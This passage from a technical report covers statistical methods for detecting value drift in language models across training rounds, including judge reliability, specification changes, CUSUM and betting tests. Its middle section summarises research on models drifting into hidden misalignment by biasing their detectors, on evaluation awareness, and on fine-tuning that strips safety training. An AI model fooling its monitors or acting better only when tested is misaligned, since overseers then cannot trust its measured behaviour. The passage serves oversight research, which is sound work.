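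A written specification can be a misleading baseline if judges misapply it. Under one statement in OpenAI's specification, models should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Most models that Ahmed and colleagues tested scored badly on this statement. The judges' explanations showed that they had failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save the person's life. The judges had applied the statement literally and missed its purpose. Under this scoring, a model that drifted towards vaguer and less useful advice in emergencies would appear to improve.

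A specification can also be too coarse to detect some drift. Zhang and colleagues describe a user in a dangerous situation who asks how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested other ways of staying safe, while others only refused, and the judges passed them all. A model could drift from the first kind of answer to the second over 20 rounds without lowering its score. Either of the other baselines could reveal that drift if the probe set measures helpfulness.

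Even in OpenAI's own test, Guo and Wolfe used only 596 prompts for 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause. A model that stopped following one clause altogether might fail three prompts and lose 0.5 points, far below the 3.7 points needed to tell two models apart. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur in real use.

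Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, supports publishing such scores but cautions that readers may not know whether 95% adherence is good, or whether 98% is meaningfully better. Chan adds that pressure to show high adherence could lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out rules that their models have trouble following.

### How consistently judges apply a specification

Zhang and colleagues had three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each judge 5,000 answers against the full Model Spec. Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.42.

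If a developer switched from Claude to o3 between rounds, measured compliance would rise by 12.6 points even if the model being trained had not changed. That is nearly five times the detection threshold in the running example.

Subtracting a constant to correct for the stricter judge wouldn't fix individual verdicts, because no judge was always the strictest. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude failed it for leaving out well-established theories. On a question about how banks assess loans, Claude passed the answer, but o3 failed it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. These scenarios were designed to be difficult, so the judges should agree more often on ordinary requests.

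Averages are steadier than single verdicts. Ahmed and colleagues used each developer's model to judge that developer's models against the developer's guidelines. Anthropic's models scored 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The scores were not very different when they instead averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies.

A judge's performance seems to depend heavily on how narrow the question is. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models follow research-integrity norms, and its two judges, using a fixed decision rubric, agreed on 96.3% of more than 20,000 answers. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge checks whether an answer commits one particular violation. Its agreement with people, measured by a related kappa, was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between people.

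*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 AI judges with human raters in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but the judges' agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of that level. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Three judges that agree may therefore share a mistake, and a majority vote, which Zhang and colleagues used for most of their results, won't remove it.

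Judge error matters most for the specification baseline. A constant error cancels when the developer subtracts one checkpoint's score from another's, but it stays in full in v(t) − s, the gap between a checkpoint's score and the specification. Measuring that gap therefore requires a judge that agrees with people. Setting s at 97% to allow for mislabelled refusals works only if someone has checked the judge against human labels.

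Some evidence suggests that comparisons between systems can be reliable even when the judge is poor. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested legal reasoning about European human-rights cases under three set-ups. Three AI judges and three human annotators all ranked the set-ups in the same order, although each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) likewise found that AI judges matched people much better on a model's average than on single answers, except on deference, where the match was poor even on averages. That is worrying for anyone tracking sycophancy, a closely related trait.

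Developers can narrow the judge's task by attaching a short rubric to each prompt that explains what compliance means in that case. Guo and Wolfe did this and found that the rubrics made the scores more accurate, although in theory the specification should be enough. Their judge, GPT-5 Thinking, rates each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-5 Thinking also scored highest of the models tested. That score may be accurate, but a second judge from another company would help to rule out bias in its favour.

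A judge's training can also affect how it interprets a specification. OpenAI found that people agreed with its specification-based ranking model about 80% of the time, and noted that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec.

### When the specification changes midway

OpenAI revised its Model Spec three times between September and December 2025, and again in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic overhauled Claude's constitution in January 2026, moving away from a simple list. Any long series of post-training rounds is likely to span at least one such change.

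The earlier example of a model that loses 0.3 points per round can also show how a revision affects a drift record. After round 10, the developer decides that 100 of the 1,000 requests, such as questions about how lock-picking works, should get a careful answer instead of a refusal. The rule for the other 900 stays the same. M(11) comes out before training has caught up with the new text. M(12) has learned the new rule and answers 90 of the 100, as do all later checkpoints.

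The second column of the table shows what the developer would record by scoring each checkpoint against the text in force at the time.

| Checkpoint | As recorded | All scored by old text | All scored by new text | The 900 unchanged requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M(0) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| M(10) | 87.0% | 87.0% | 79.6% | 87.0% |
| M(11) | 79.4% | 86.7% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| M(12) | 86.8% | 78.8% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
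| M(20) | 84.6% | 76.6% | 84.6% | 84.0% |

The record shows a drop of 7.6 points in round 11 and a recovery in round 12. The model hardly changed in round 11. Nearly all of the drop came from a change in the text, because M(11) still refused lock-picking questions that it was now supposed to answer.

Rescoring every checkpoint by the new text removes the false drop. M(10) and M(11) now differ by only 0.2 points, and the jump in round 12 correctly appears as the effect of training on the new rule. But the rescored series also rises by 2.6 points from M(0) to M(20), which looks like progress only because the intended change added 8.0 points and offset a loss of 5.4 points on everything else. Scoring every checkpoint by the old text exaggerates the loss, because most of the resulting 13.4-point fall is intended.

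Only the last column isolates the value drift, a steady loss of 6 points. A full fix therefore requires the developer to rescore all the old checkpoints against the new text and report scores for changed and unchanged rules separately.

If a revision only changes how to judge existing requests, rescoring takes little work because the developer can send the saved answers back to the judge. Scoring them all with one judge in one session also keeps changes in the judge from affecting the comparison. But a new rule may need new prompts. OpenAI's December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and a probe set without teenage users has no saved answers that test those principles. The developer would have to run the old checkpoints on new prompts, which is another reason to keep those checkpoints.

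In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda scored old and new models against the same text. They split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and tested models in long adversarial conversations. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. A change of text can't explain that fall, but Sonnet 4, like GPT-4o, may have been penalized under rules newer than the model. OpenAI considers this effect small for its own models. Anyone could measure it by scoring those models again against an older version of the Model Spec, since OpenAI said it would publish new versions in a public repository.

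Revisions create a subtler problem if the developer changes the text to match the model. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually writes the document to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present. OpenAI treats training that teaches behaviour in conflict with the text as a serious bug, and adjusts either the behaviour or the Model Spec. Both practices are reasonable, and some rules do turn out to be mistaken. But if the developer scores each model only against the latest text, the gap can stay at 3 points for years while the model and the text change together. The comparison then has the same weakness as one with the previous checkpoint. Scoring each model against the first version of the specification as well would reveal the change, as a comparison with an anchor model does.

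### Drift that a fixed measure does not register

All three baselines share the term v(t), which comes from a probe set and a judge. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, examines what might happen if developers rely on such a measure for too long. Its Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment at every step using fixed and unreliable metrics.

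Developers correct or discard models when they catch them drifting, but models whose drift escapes the tests stay in use. If the tests never change, the kind of drift they miss should become more common over time. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a model trained for long enough against a fixed reward model learns to exploit the reward model's flaws.

Clymer and colleagues built two toy models. The first simulates 10,000 AI agents that all start out aligned. Each agent has a fixed probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and a second trait that determines whether the developer can detect its misalignment. At every step, some agents become misaligned. The developer removes the ones it can detect and replaces them with aligned agents whose traits are sampled from the current population.

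Drift in this simulation was surprisingly slow. After n steps, the developer has removed most of the agents that drift within n steps, so a typical survivor takes roughly n more steps to drift. Its chance of drifting at the next step is therefore roughly proportional to 1/n, and these chances add up to about ln n. As a result, the population loses about as much alignment between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 10 and 20. This result depends on how many slow-drifting agents there are at the start. If there are few, undetectable misalignment builds up before drift slows.

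The second toy model imitates gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, with just four adjustable numbers: capability, alignment, the detector's bias and the detector's variance. Training minimises

loss = −(capability + detector reading + occasional penalty),

where the detector reading is the smaller of 1 and (alignment + bias) × noise. The noise averages 1. The occasional penalty appears at random and pushes alignment down slightly.

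The reading depends on the sum of alignment and bias. Training can raise a low reading by improving alignment or by biasing the detector upward, and the training signal favors both equally. If there is no noise and a random nudge lowers alignment from 1.00 to 0.98, training raises alignment and bias equally until their sum is back at 1, which leaves alignment at 0.99 and bias at 0.01. After 50 such nudges, alignment has fallen to 0.50 and the detector still reads 1.00. Noise makes this worse, because a fully aligned model sometimes gets a low reading by chance, and raising the bias makes that rarer.

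In the running example, this invalidates the argument that a judge's errors cancel, because they cancel only if they are equal for both checkpoints. If training has taught M(20) to look 6 points better to the judge than it is, a real loss of 6 points would not show up in any of the three comparisons.

The toy model assumes that fooling the detector carries no penalty. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for biasing it, alignment no longer fell to zero. Real models may face a similar penalty if a lie detector relies on internal features that the model also needs for its work.

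How much this matters also depends on how the developer uses the score. Training directly on the judge's verdicts applies optimization pressure at every step, while using them to accept or reject 20 checkpoints applies far less. A cautious developer could keep one probe set out of both training and release decisions, and add new probes over time. The developer would also have to run the new probes on old checkpoints, for the same reason as with a revised specification.

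For the hypothesis to hold in general, there must be a reason for models to drift towards hidden misalignment in particular. An aligned model is a rather specific thing, so random changes might be expected to spoil it. But, as Clymer and colleagues point out, a model that is misaligned and also passes every test is rather specific too. The usual way to break this symmetry is a counting argument, which needs three claims to be true:

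1. Among all the possible settings of a model's weights, far more produce hidden misalignment than alignment.
2. A path connects the two kinds of setting along which performance in training stays good. Otherwise training would push the model back.
3. Over many training steps, models tend to end up in the larger region, wherever they started.

Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these claims, and they find the wider evidence mixed. In support of the claims, they cite experiments in which harmless fine-tuning removed a model's safety training, and others in which training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective. Against the claims, they note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero still reasoned in a mostly benign way despite having no training in honesty or harmlessness. They think most misalignment seen so far looks like personas from the original training text or behaviour that reinforcement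 learning had rewarded.

A small experiment tested whether fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following data changed two models' willingness to break the law to protect themselves. Llama-3-70B barely changed. GPT-4o-mini got worse and then better, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents, and that even if it is true, drift may be too slow to matter. They leave open whether it will hold for more capable systems, which might be better at hiding misalignment. The models they discuss go up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its later assessment of Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could make a fixed probe set unreliable, even without any of the dynamics in the toy models.

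### Drift patterns and baselines

The table assumes that the probe set covers the behaviour in question, except in the last row, and that the developer looks at each comparison separately, round by round.

| Pattern | Previous checkpoint | Anchor model | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss in every round | Misses it | Detects it once the total is large enough | Shows a growing shortfall |
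| Large loss in one round | Detects it and identifies the round | Detects it, unless earlier gains offset it | Detects it if the score ends up below target |
| Gains, then a slow return to the starting level | Misses the decline | Misses the decline | Shows a shortfall if the starting level was below target |
| Temporary loss, then full recovery | Detects it only if single steps are large | Detects it only while the loss lasts | Detects it only while the loss lasts |
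| Fault already present in the anchor model | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Intended change after a revised specification | Flags it once, if it is large | Flags it in every later round | Accepts it, once old checkpoints are rescored |
| Change within what the specification allows | Detects it if the step is large | Detects it once the total is large enough | Misses it |
| Change that the probe set or judge cannot register | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

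## Testing after every round while controlling false alarms

The comparisons so far were mostly for a developer who runs each test once. In practice, the developer tests every new checkpoint, and each test is another chance to mistake noise for drift.

### How false alarms add up

In the 20-round example, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent (1 − 0.95^20).

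Per-round tests aren't independent, because neighbouring comparisons share a checkpoint. If M(7) happens to score 2 points too low, the developer sees a false drop from M(6) to M(7) and then a false recovery from M(7) to M(8). False alarms therefore tend to come in pairs, and the chance of at least one in 20 rounds is a little under 60%.

Comparisons with the anchor model all use the same measurement of M(0). The chance of at least one false alarm falls further, to about 42%, but a false alarm is likely to recur because it usually comes from random error in that measurement. Five alarms in a row may therefore be little more evidence of drift than one.

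Sequential tests combine evidence from successive rounds instead of tightening the threshold for every test, which would make small losses even harder to detect.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954 to inspect a continuing process. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes monitoring deployed language models with similar methods, including their refusal behaviour. The monitor turns each interaction into a score and raises an alarm when a running statistic passes a limit.

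CUSUM's running statistic is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k),

starting from S(0) = 0. Here x(t) is the loss measured in round t, k is an allowance that the developer subtracts every time, and the alarm goes off when S(t) reaches a limit h. Losses larger than k push the sum up, smaller ones pull it down, and it never goes below zero, so a long good spell can't build up credit against a later decline.

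For the model that loses 0.3 points per round, the developer can run CUSUM, with k = 1 and h = 4, on either the per-round loss or the total loss since M(0). We ignore noise for now.

| Round | Per-round loss | S(t) from per-round losses | Loss since M(0) | S(t) from losses since M(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
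| 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.0 (alarm) |

With per-round losses, the sum stays at zero however long the drift continues, because each round's loss of 0.3 points is less than the allowance. Measuring losses from M(0) instead triggers the alarm at round 8, when the model has lost 2.4 points.

The per-round version fails because k is then a rate of decline that the developer agrees to ignore, however long it continues. If k were 0.1, the sum would grow by 0.2 per round and reach 4 at round 20. If k were zero, the intermediate scores would cancel and S(t) would be the drop from the highest score so far, which is the comparison with the best earlier checkpoint. But a smaller k also lets more noise into the sum, so the developer would need a higher h.

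*CGR-CUSUM* (2022), which applies the method to hospital quality control, recommends setting h either by simulating the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period or by fixing the average run length, which is the average number of readings before a false alarm. If the developer knows M(0)'s refusal rate exactly and measures every later checkpoint on 1,000 requests, then with k = 1 and h = 4 the average run length is tens of thousands of rounds, according to a standard approximation.

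### When the developer measures the anchor only once

That figure drops sharply if the developer doesn't know M(0)'s rate exactly. Suppose the only measurement of M(0) was 0.95 points (one standard error) too high. Every later checkpoint then seems to have lost 0.95 points. The errors in later measurements vary and partly cancel, but this one enters the sum every round and uses up almost the whole allowance. The average time to a false alarm falls to about 35 rounds, or to about five if the measurement was two standard errors too high.

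An error in the other direction hides real drift. If M(0) scored 0.95 points too low, the noise-free alarm in the table would come at round 12 instead of round 8.

Factories have the same problem. According to *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011), people usually estimate the normal behaviour of a process from a sample and then ignore the estimation error. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that estimated control limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases.

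The simplest remedy is a larger reference sample. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 groups of reference readings for anyone who needs a firm guarantee. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) also recommends at least 100 for a related chart, and widens the alarm limits to allow for the remaining error. Wider limits delay the detection of real changes.

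Unlike a factory, a developer with a frozen copy of M(0) can shrink the error in its baseline estimate by rerunning the copy in every test session, as Kaplan does. Measuring M(0) on many thousands of requests before round 1 would be better still, because this error does the most harm early in the series.

Another remedy is a self-starting CUSUM, which begins with a short warm-up sample. *CUSUM ARL* (2019) argues that this solves the estimation problem completely if the user gathers fresh warm-up readings after each alarm. This suits a factory, where someone repairs the machine before restarting the chart. But a developer who took fresh readings from a drifted checkpoint would make that checkpoint the new baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found a similar trade-off in simulations of groups of AI agents, where fixed baselines flagged legitimate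 learning and moving baselines missed slow sabotage.

### Testing by betting

CUSUM needs a limit h that suits the noise, but a newer family of tests controls false alarms without a model of the noise. These tests treat evidence as winnings in a betting game.

The developer starts with a wealth of 1 and puts the same randomly chosen request to M(0) and the current checkpoint. Let X be 1 if M(0) refuses and the new checkpoint complies, −1 if the reverse happens, and 0 if they do the same thing. The developer then multiplies the wealth by

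1 + λX,

where λ, the stake, is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chose before seeing the answers. With λ = 0.5, each newly lost refusal multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each newly gained one halves it.

If the refusal rate hasn't fallen, X averages zero or less, so the game is fair or unfavourable and no staking strategy can raise the expected wealth above 1. The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α in such a game is at most α. For α = 0.05, the developer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If more than one in 20 unchanged models reached 20, a gambler who stopped there each time would end up with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair or unfavourable game.

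Ville's inequality holds no matter how often the developer checks the wealth or when they stop. It also covers all the rounds together, as long as one continuous series of bets runs through them.

Suppose M(20) complies where M(0) refused on 8% of all requests and refuses where M(0) answered on 2%, so its refusal rate is 6 points lower. With λ = 0.5, the wealth grows by about 1.9% per request on average and reaches 20 after about 160 requests, compared with the 1,000 requests used in the fixed test.

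Tiny changes are still hard to detect by betting. In the earlier paired example of a 0.3-point loss, 13 of 1,000 requests flipped to compliance and 10 flipped the other way. With a stake of λ = 0.5, the developer would tend to lose money over many requests despite being right about the direction. The best stake is about 0.13, and even that takes about 15,000 requests to reach 20. Since nobody knows the best stake in advance, practical versions adjust it using past results.

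**Tolerating a small change.** To allow a loss of up to δ, the developer replaces X with X − δ:

1 + λ(X − δ).

The developer now wins on average only if the loss exceeds δ. With a tolerance of 2 points (δ = 0.02) and λ = 0.5, the developer's wealth falls by 1% on every request where the models agree. Detecting the 6-point loss takes about 350 requests instead of 160.

The tolerance can delay detection of drift that starts late. An unchanged model that disagrees with M(0) on 2% of requests, equally often in each direction, would reduce the wealth to about two millionths over a single round of 1,000 requests. The wealth would have to recover from that loss before later drift could trigger an alarm.

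CUSUM's reset also solves this problem. The developer starts a new bet at every observation and tracks the one with the most wealth, so old losses don't matter. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe this construction in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. It guarantees an average of at least 1/α observations before a false alarm, which is a weaker guarantee than Ville's. At α = 0.05, it permits a false alarm every 20 requests on average, so for 20 rounds of 1,000 requests the developer would have to set 1/α to 20,000 or more.

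Their own method estimates normal behaviour from a calibration set, so the guarantee becomes exact only as that set grows very large. In their experiments, sets as small as 30 were enough to control false alarms. The method also lets the bettor change what it tests for as data arrive, for example by having a language model suggest how the texts have changed. On three real datasets, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

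### A betting test for shifts in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to the comparison of two language models. Their test sends each prompt to a baseline model and a current model, and a scoring function rates both answers from 0 to 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, learns to tell the two sets of scores apart. Each pair of scores, b from the baseline and b′ from the current model, multiplies the wealth by

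(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε),

where ε is the tolerated distance between the two distributions of scores. If the true distance is at most ε, the top line averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε). The game therefore can't be profitable, and Ville's inequality applies.

Richter and colleagues first tested the version with no tolerance. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to remove their safety training, saved ten checkpoints of each, and scored the toxicity of the answers. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected a difference from the original almost 80% of the time even for the closest Llama checkpoints. They needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had moved further. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

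They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks. They based the strictest tolerance, ε = 0.0038, on how far the original model's toxicity scores moved when only its sampling settings changed. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five models in every run of 4,000 prompts. The model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was more toxic than a version of Llama deliberately tuned to refuse less.

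Detection rates fell as ε approached each model's true distance from the original, as they should. For one model, the test raised 3 false alarms in 24 runs at two settings of ε. That could be due to chance or to error in estimating the true distance.

An alarm can reflect better performance, as it did in a translation test. Richter and colleagues set ε at the change caused by adding worked examples to Llama's prompts, then compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. The test detected a difference in nearly every run after 100 samples because Aya translated much better. The distance measures any change in the scores, so a developer who cares only about declines needs a one-sided bet like the one on refusals.

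The audit compares one model with one baseline, and Richter and colleagues didn't run it over successive rounds. If the developer replaced the baseline after every round, each round would allow a further ε of change. The test also needs a scoring function, which Richter and colleagues consider an open problem for behaviours such as deception. It isn't designed to find rare behaviour, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers.

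Later work applies change detection to commercial models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Its method compares two adjacent windows of 24 readings, so it suits sudden replacements better than gradual drift. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares the current model with an initial reference to test whether the model has changed at all. That test is useful to a customer who was promised a fixed model, but a developer already knows that every round changes the weights and needs a test that tolerates harmless changes.

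### Telling model drift from judge drift

All of these tests can raise a false alarm if the judge changes. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, adds a second betting test that monitors only the judge. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside a set of answers that people have already scored. (Li calls these answers anchors, but they are not an anchor model.) The current judge regularly rescores them, and the test checks whether the gap between its scores and the human scores has changed. Further training of the model can't alter these old answers, so only a change in the judge can change the gap.

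If the reference test raises an alarm before the main test does, or within a set period afterward, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the change to the model. If both have changed, the rule still points to the judge, because an alarm from the main test isn't trustworthy when the judge has changed.

Li tested this on assistant answers and on summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. The judge changed at item 300 in one of three ways: a real switch from one Gemini model to another that scored slightly more generously, a stricter scoring prompt, or an artificial shift. The judge re-scored one of 200 reference items after every five new items.

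Li gave the same reference scores to two older methods. The first was a rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry's default. It compares a recent window of scores with the baseline at the 5% level and repeats the test after each new score. The second was Page-Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM that raises an alarm when a running total of deviations rises far enough above its lowest point so far. Li set its threshold using 60 extra streams in which nothing changed.

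| Result | Betting test | Rolling z-test | Page-Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, assistant answers | 3% | 75% | 8% |
| False alarms, summaries | 3% | 67% | 3% |
| New judge detected, assistant answers | 97% | 73% | 8% |
| New judge detected, summaries | 83% | 83% | 40% |
| Stricter prompt detected, assistant answers | 97% | 73% | 65% |
| Stricter prompt detected, summaries | 100% | 83% | 100% |

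The rolling z-test was the fastest, but it gave a false alarm on most of the unchanged streams. In 16 of 60 streams of assistant answers, it raised the alarm before the change happened. Page-Hinkley kept false alarms low but missed most of the small shifts from the new judge. The betting test did best overall, although it was slow to detect those small shifts, needing a median of about 500 stream items, or 100 re-scored reference items.

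The reference test also has to be fast enough. When it used only 50 items, re-scored once every 20 stream items, the main test usually raised its alarm first. In the artificial shift, Li's rule then attributed the change to the model in 48 of 60 streams in which only the judge had changed.

Li's baseline avoids the badly measured anchor. The original judge scores every reference item once, and the average of these saved scores is the exact baseline for that collection, assuming the judge would give each item the same score again. A developer could also treat M(0)'s saved answers to the 1,000 requests as an exact baseline, but would then be testing for drift on those particular requests, and M(0) might answer them differently on another run.

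Reference items don't solve every problem with judges. If training has taught M(20) to exploit a weakness the judge always had, the judge's scores on old answers won't change. And if the developer revises the specification, people have to score the reference items again.

### Showing that a change is small

If a test raises no alarm, the model may still have changed, because there may have been too little data to detect the change. A developer who wanted to avoid alarms could do so by testing less. With 100 requests per checkpoint instead of 1,000, the detection threshold rises to 8.3 points, so a measured loss of 8 points would count as "no change detected".

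Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the change is at least as large as a margin unless the data show otherwise. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and the other to rule out a gain that large. The developer claims equivalence only if both tests succeed.

Suppose M(7) scores 0.5 points below M(6), with the usual standard error of 1.34 points. The ordinary test detects no change. At the 5% level, each one-sided test rules out values more than 1.645 standard errors, or 2.2 points, from the measured change. Together, the two tests rule out losses above 2.7 points and gains above 1.7. The developer can therefore claim that the change is within a margin of 3 points, but not within 2.

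With 1,000 requests, even a measured change of exactly zero wouldn't show that the true change is within 2 points. The developer would need about 3,900 requests per checkpoint for an unchanged model to pass 80% of the time. If only losses matter, the developer needs just one of the two tests and about 2,800 requests per checkpoint.

The choice of baseline still matters. A model that loses 0.3 points per round is always within 2 points of its predecessor, so a large enough equivalence test against the predecessor would correctly pass all 20 rounds. But the model is no longer within 2 points of M(0) by round 7, when the total loss reaches 2.1 points.

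Choosing the margin is the hardest part. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, trace the fixed margin from a 1959 statistics textbook to the rules for clinical trials, and argue that people can rarely justify their choice. They propose reporting the smallest margin the data support instead. For M(7), that means reporting with 95% confidence that the loss is below 2.7 points, and letting the decision-maker judge whether 2.7 is acceptable.

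Critics object that this isn't a real test, because a margin taken from the data passes by construction, and an identical repeat of the experiment would fail it about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the reported margin should be judged by how useful it is for decisions. If a larger loss always does more harm, the margin puts an upper bound on the harm from any decision, at the stated confidence. They accept that a fixed margin is enough when the decision depends on one cut-off. A fixed margin therefore suits a release rule that blocks any loss above 2 points, but a long-term record of drift would probably be more useful with the reported margins.

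A developer might also want to compare margins at several confidence levels before choosing one, such as 2.7 points at 95% or 2.2 at 90%. With ordinary tests, choosing after seeing the results invalidates the guarantee. Koobs and Koning restore it by measuring evidence on the same scale as betting wealth. Each possible margin has a hypothetical bettor who wins if the true loss is smaller than that margin. The margin at 95% is the smallest one whose bettor's wealth has reached 20, and the margin at 90% is the smallest whose bettor's wealth has reached 10. The developer can look at the whole list before choosing, but the guarantee is weaker. It ensures only that the error rate divided by the chosen error level (5% for 95% confidence) is at most 1 on average. The margins are also usually somewhat wider.

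Two recent methods can certify that a model update made only a small change. One of them, Balachandran's DISCERN, can certify either that an update is worse by less than a set tolerance or that it is a regression. If the old and new models disagree on fewer inputs than the tolerance allows, DISCERN certifies the update without human labels, because an update can't lose more correct answers than the number of answers it changes. In replays of 785 pairs of models, it certified 56% of harmless updates this way.

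*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses four one-sided betting tests to decide whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. An AI judge predicts the result for every question, and people check one question at a time until the evidence is strong enough. In replays of four model updates on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, the method made no wrong decisions. Labelling questions at random without the judge took 5.4 times as many labels on average. The same method would also suit refusals, with people labelling each answer they check as a refusal or compliance.

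A common shortcut, which mostly skips questions on which the judge is confident, did even worse, needing 9.5 times as many labels. A rarely checked question gets a large weight when it is checked, so the bettor has to keep every stake small or a single surprise could wipe out their wealth. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same limit on stakes for estimating a single model's accuracy. For value drift, this is a reason to keep checking some of the refusals that the judge classifies with high confidence.

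## Limits on total drift and on total testing error

A sequential test controls how often a developer raises a false alarm, but it doesn't set how much drift is acceptable. A drift budget limits how far the model may move in total, however many rounds there are. For example, it might allow the refusal rate to fall at most 5 points below the anchor model's. An error budget limits the total probability of a wrong decision, for example to a 5% chance of ever approving a checkpoint that should have been blocked.

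A developer can stay within the limit on total drift but exceed the limit on total testing error, or the reverse. Suppose the release rule lets each checkpoint score up to 0.5 points below the previous one, and the tests are so precise that every decision is correct. The developer has made no testing errors, but after 20 rounds the refusal rate may have fallen from 90% to 80%. Now suppose the rule forbids any loss, but the tests are poor, and the developer approves ten checkpoints that each lose 0.2 points and ten that each gain 0.2. Half of those decisions were wrong, but the refusal rate is back at 90%.

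### Splitting a margin over ten rounds

A developer willing to lose at most 5 points over ten rounds can split the margin evenly and show in each round that M(t) is less than 0.5 points below M(t−1). Ten such losses can't add up to more than 5 points. Alternatively, the developer can compare M(t) with M(0) in every round and test against the whole 5-point margin.

Either way, the developer needs a one-sided test that rules out a loss as large as the margin. Let m be the margin, p the refusal rate of both models, and n the number of prompts that each model answers. The required n follows in four steps:

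1. The standard error of the difference between the two models is SE = √(2p(1−p)/n).
2. At the one-sided 5% level, the test rules out a loss of m only if the measured loss is at least 1.645 SE below m.
3. If the model hasn't changed, the measured loss will be below 0.842 SE in 80% of samples.
4. An unchanged model therefore passes 80% of the time if m = (1.645 + 0.842) × SE.

Solving for n gives

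n = 2p(1−p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / m².

With p = 0.90, this is 1.113 / m². Testing against the whole 5-point margin requires about 445 prompts per model per round, and testing against the 0.5-point margin requires about 44,500. Because the margin is squared, splitting it over T rounds multiplies the number of prompts by T².

*Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives essentially the same formula, provided neither rate is close to 0% or 100%. At a refusal rate of 99.5%, for example, a model would fail to refuse only about two of 445 prompts, which is too few for the normal approximation behind the formula.

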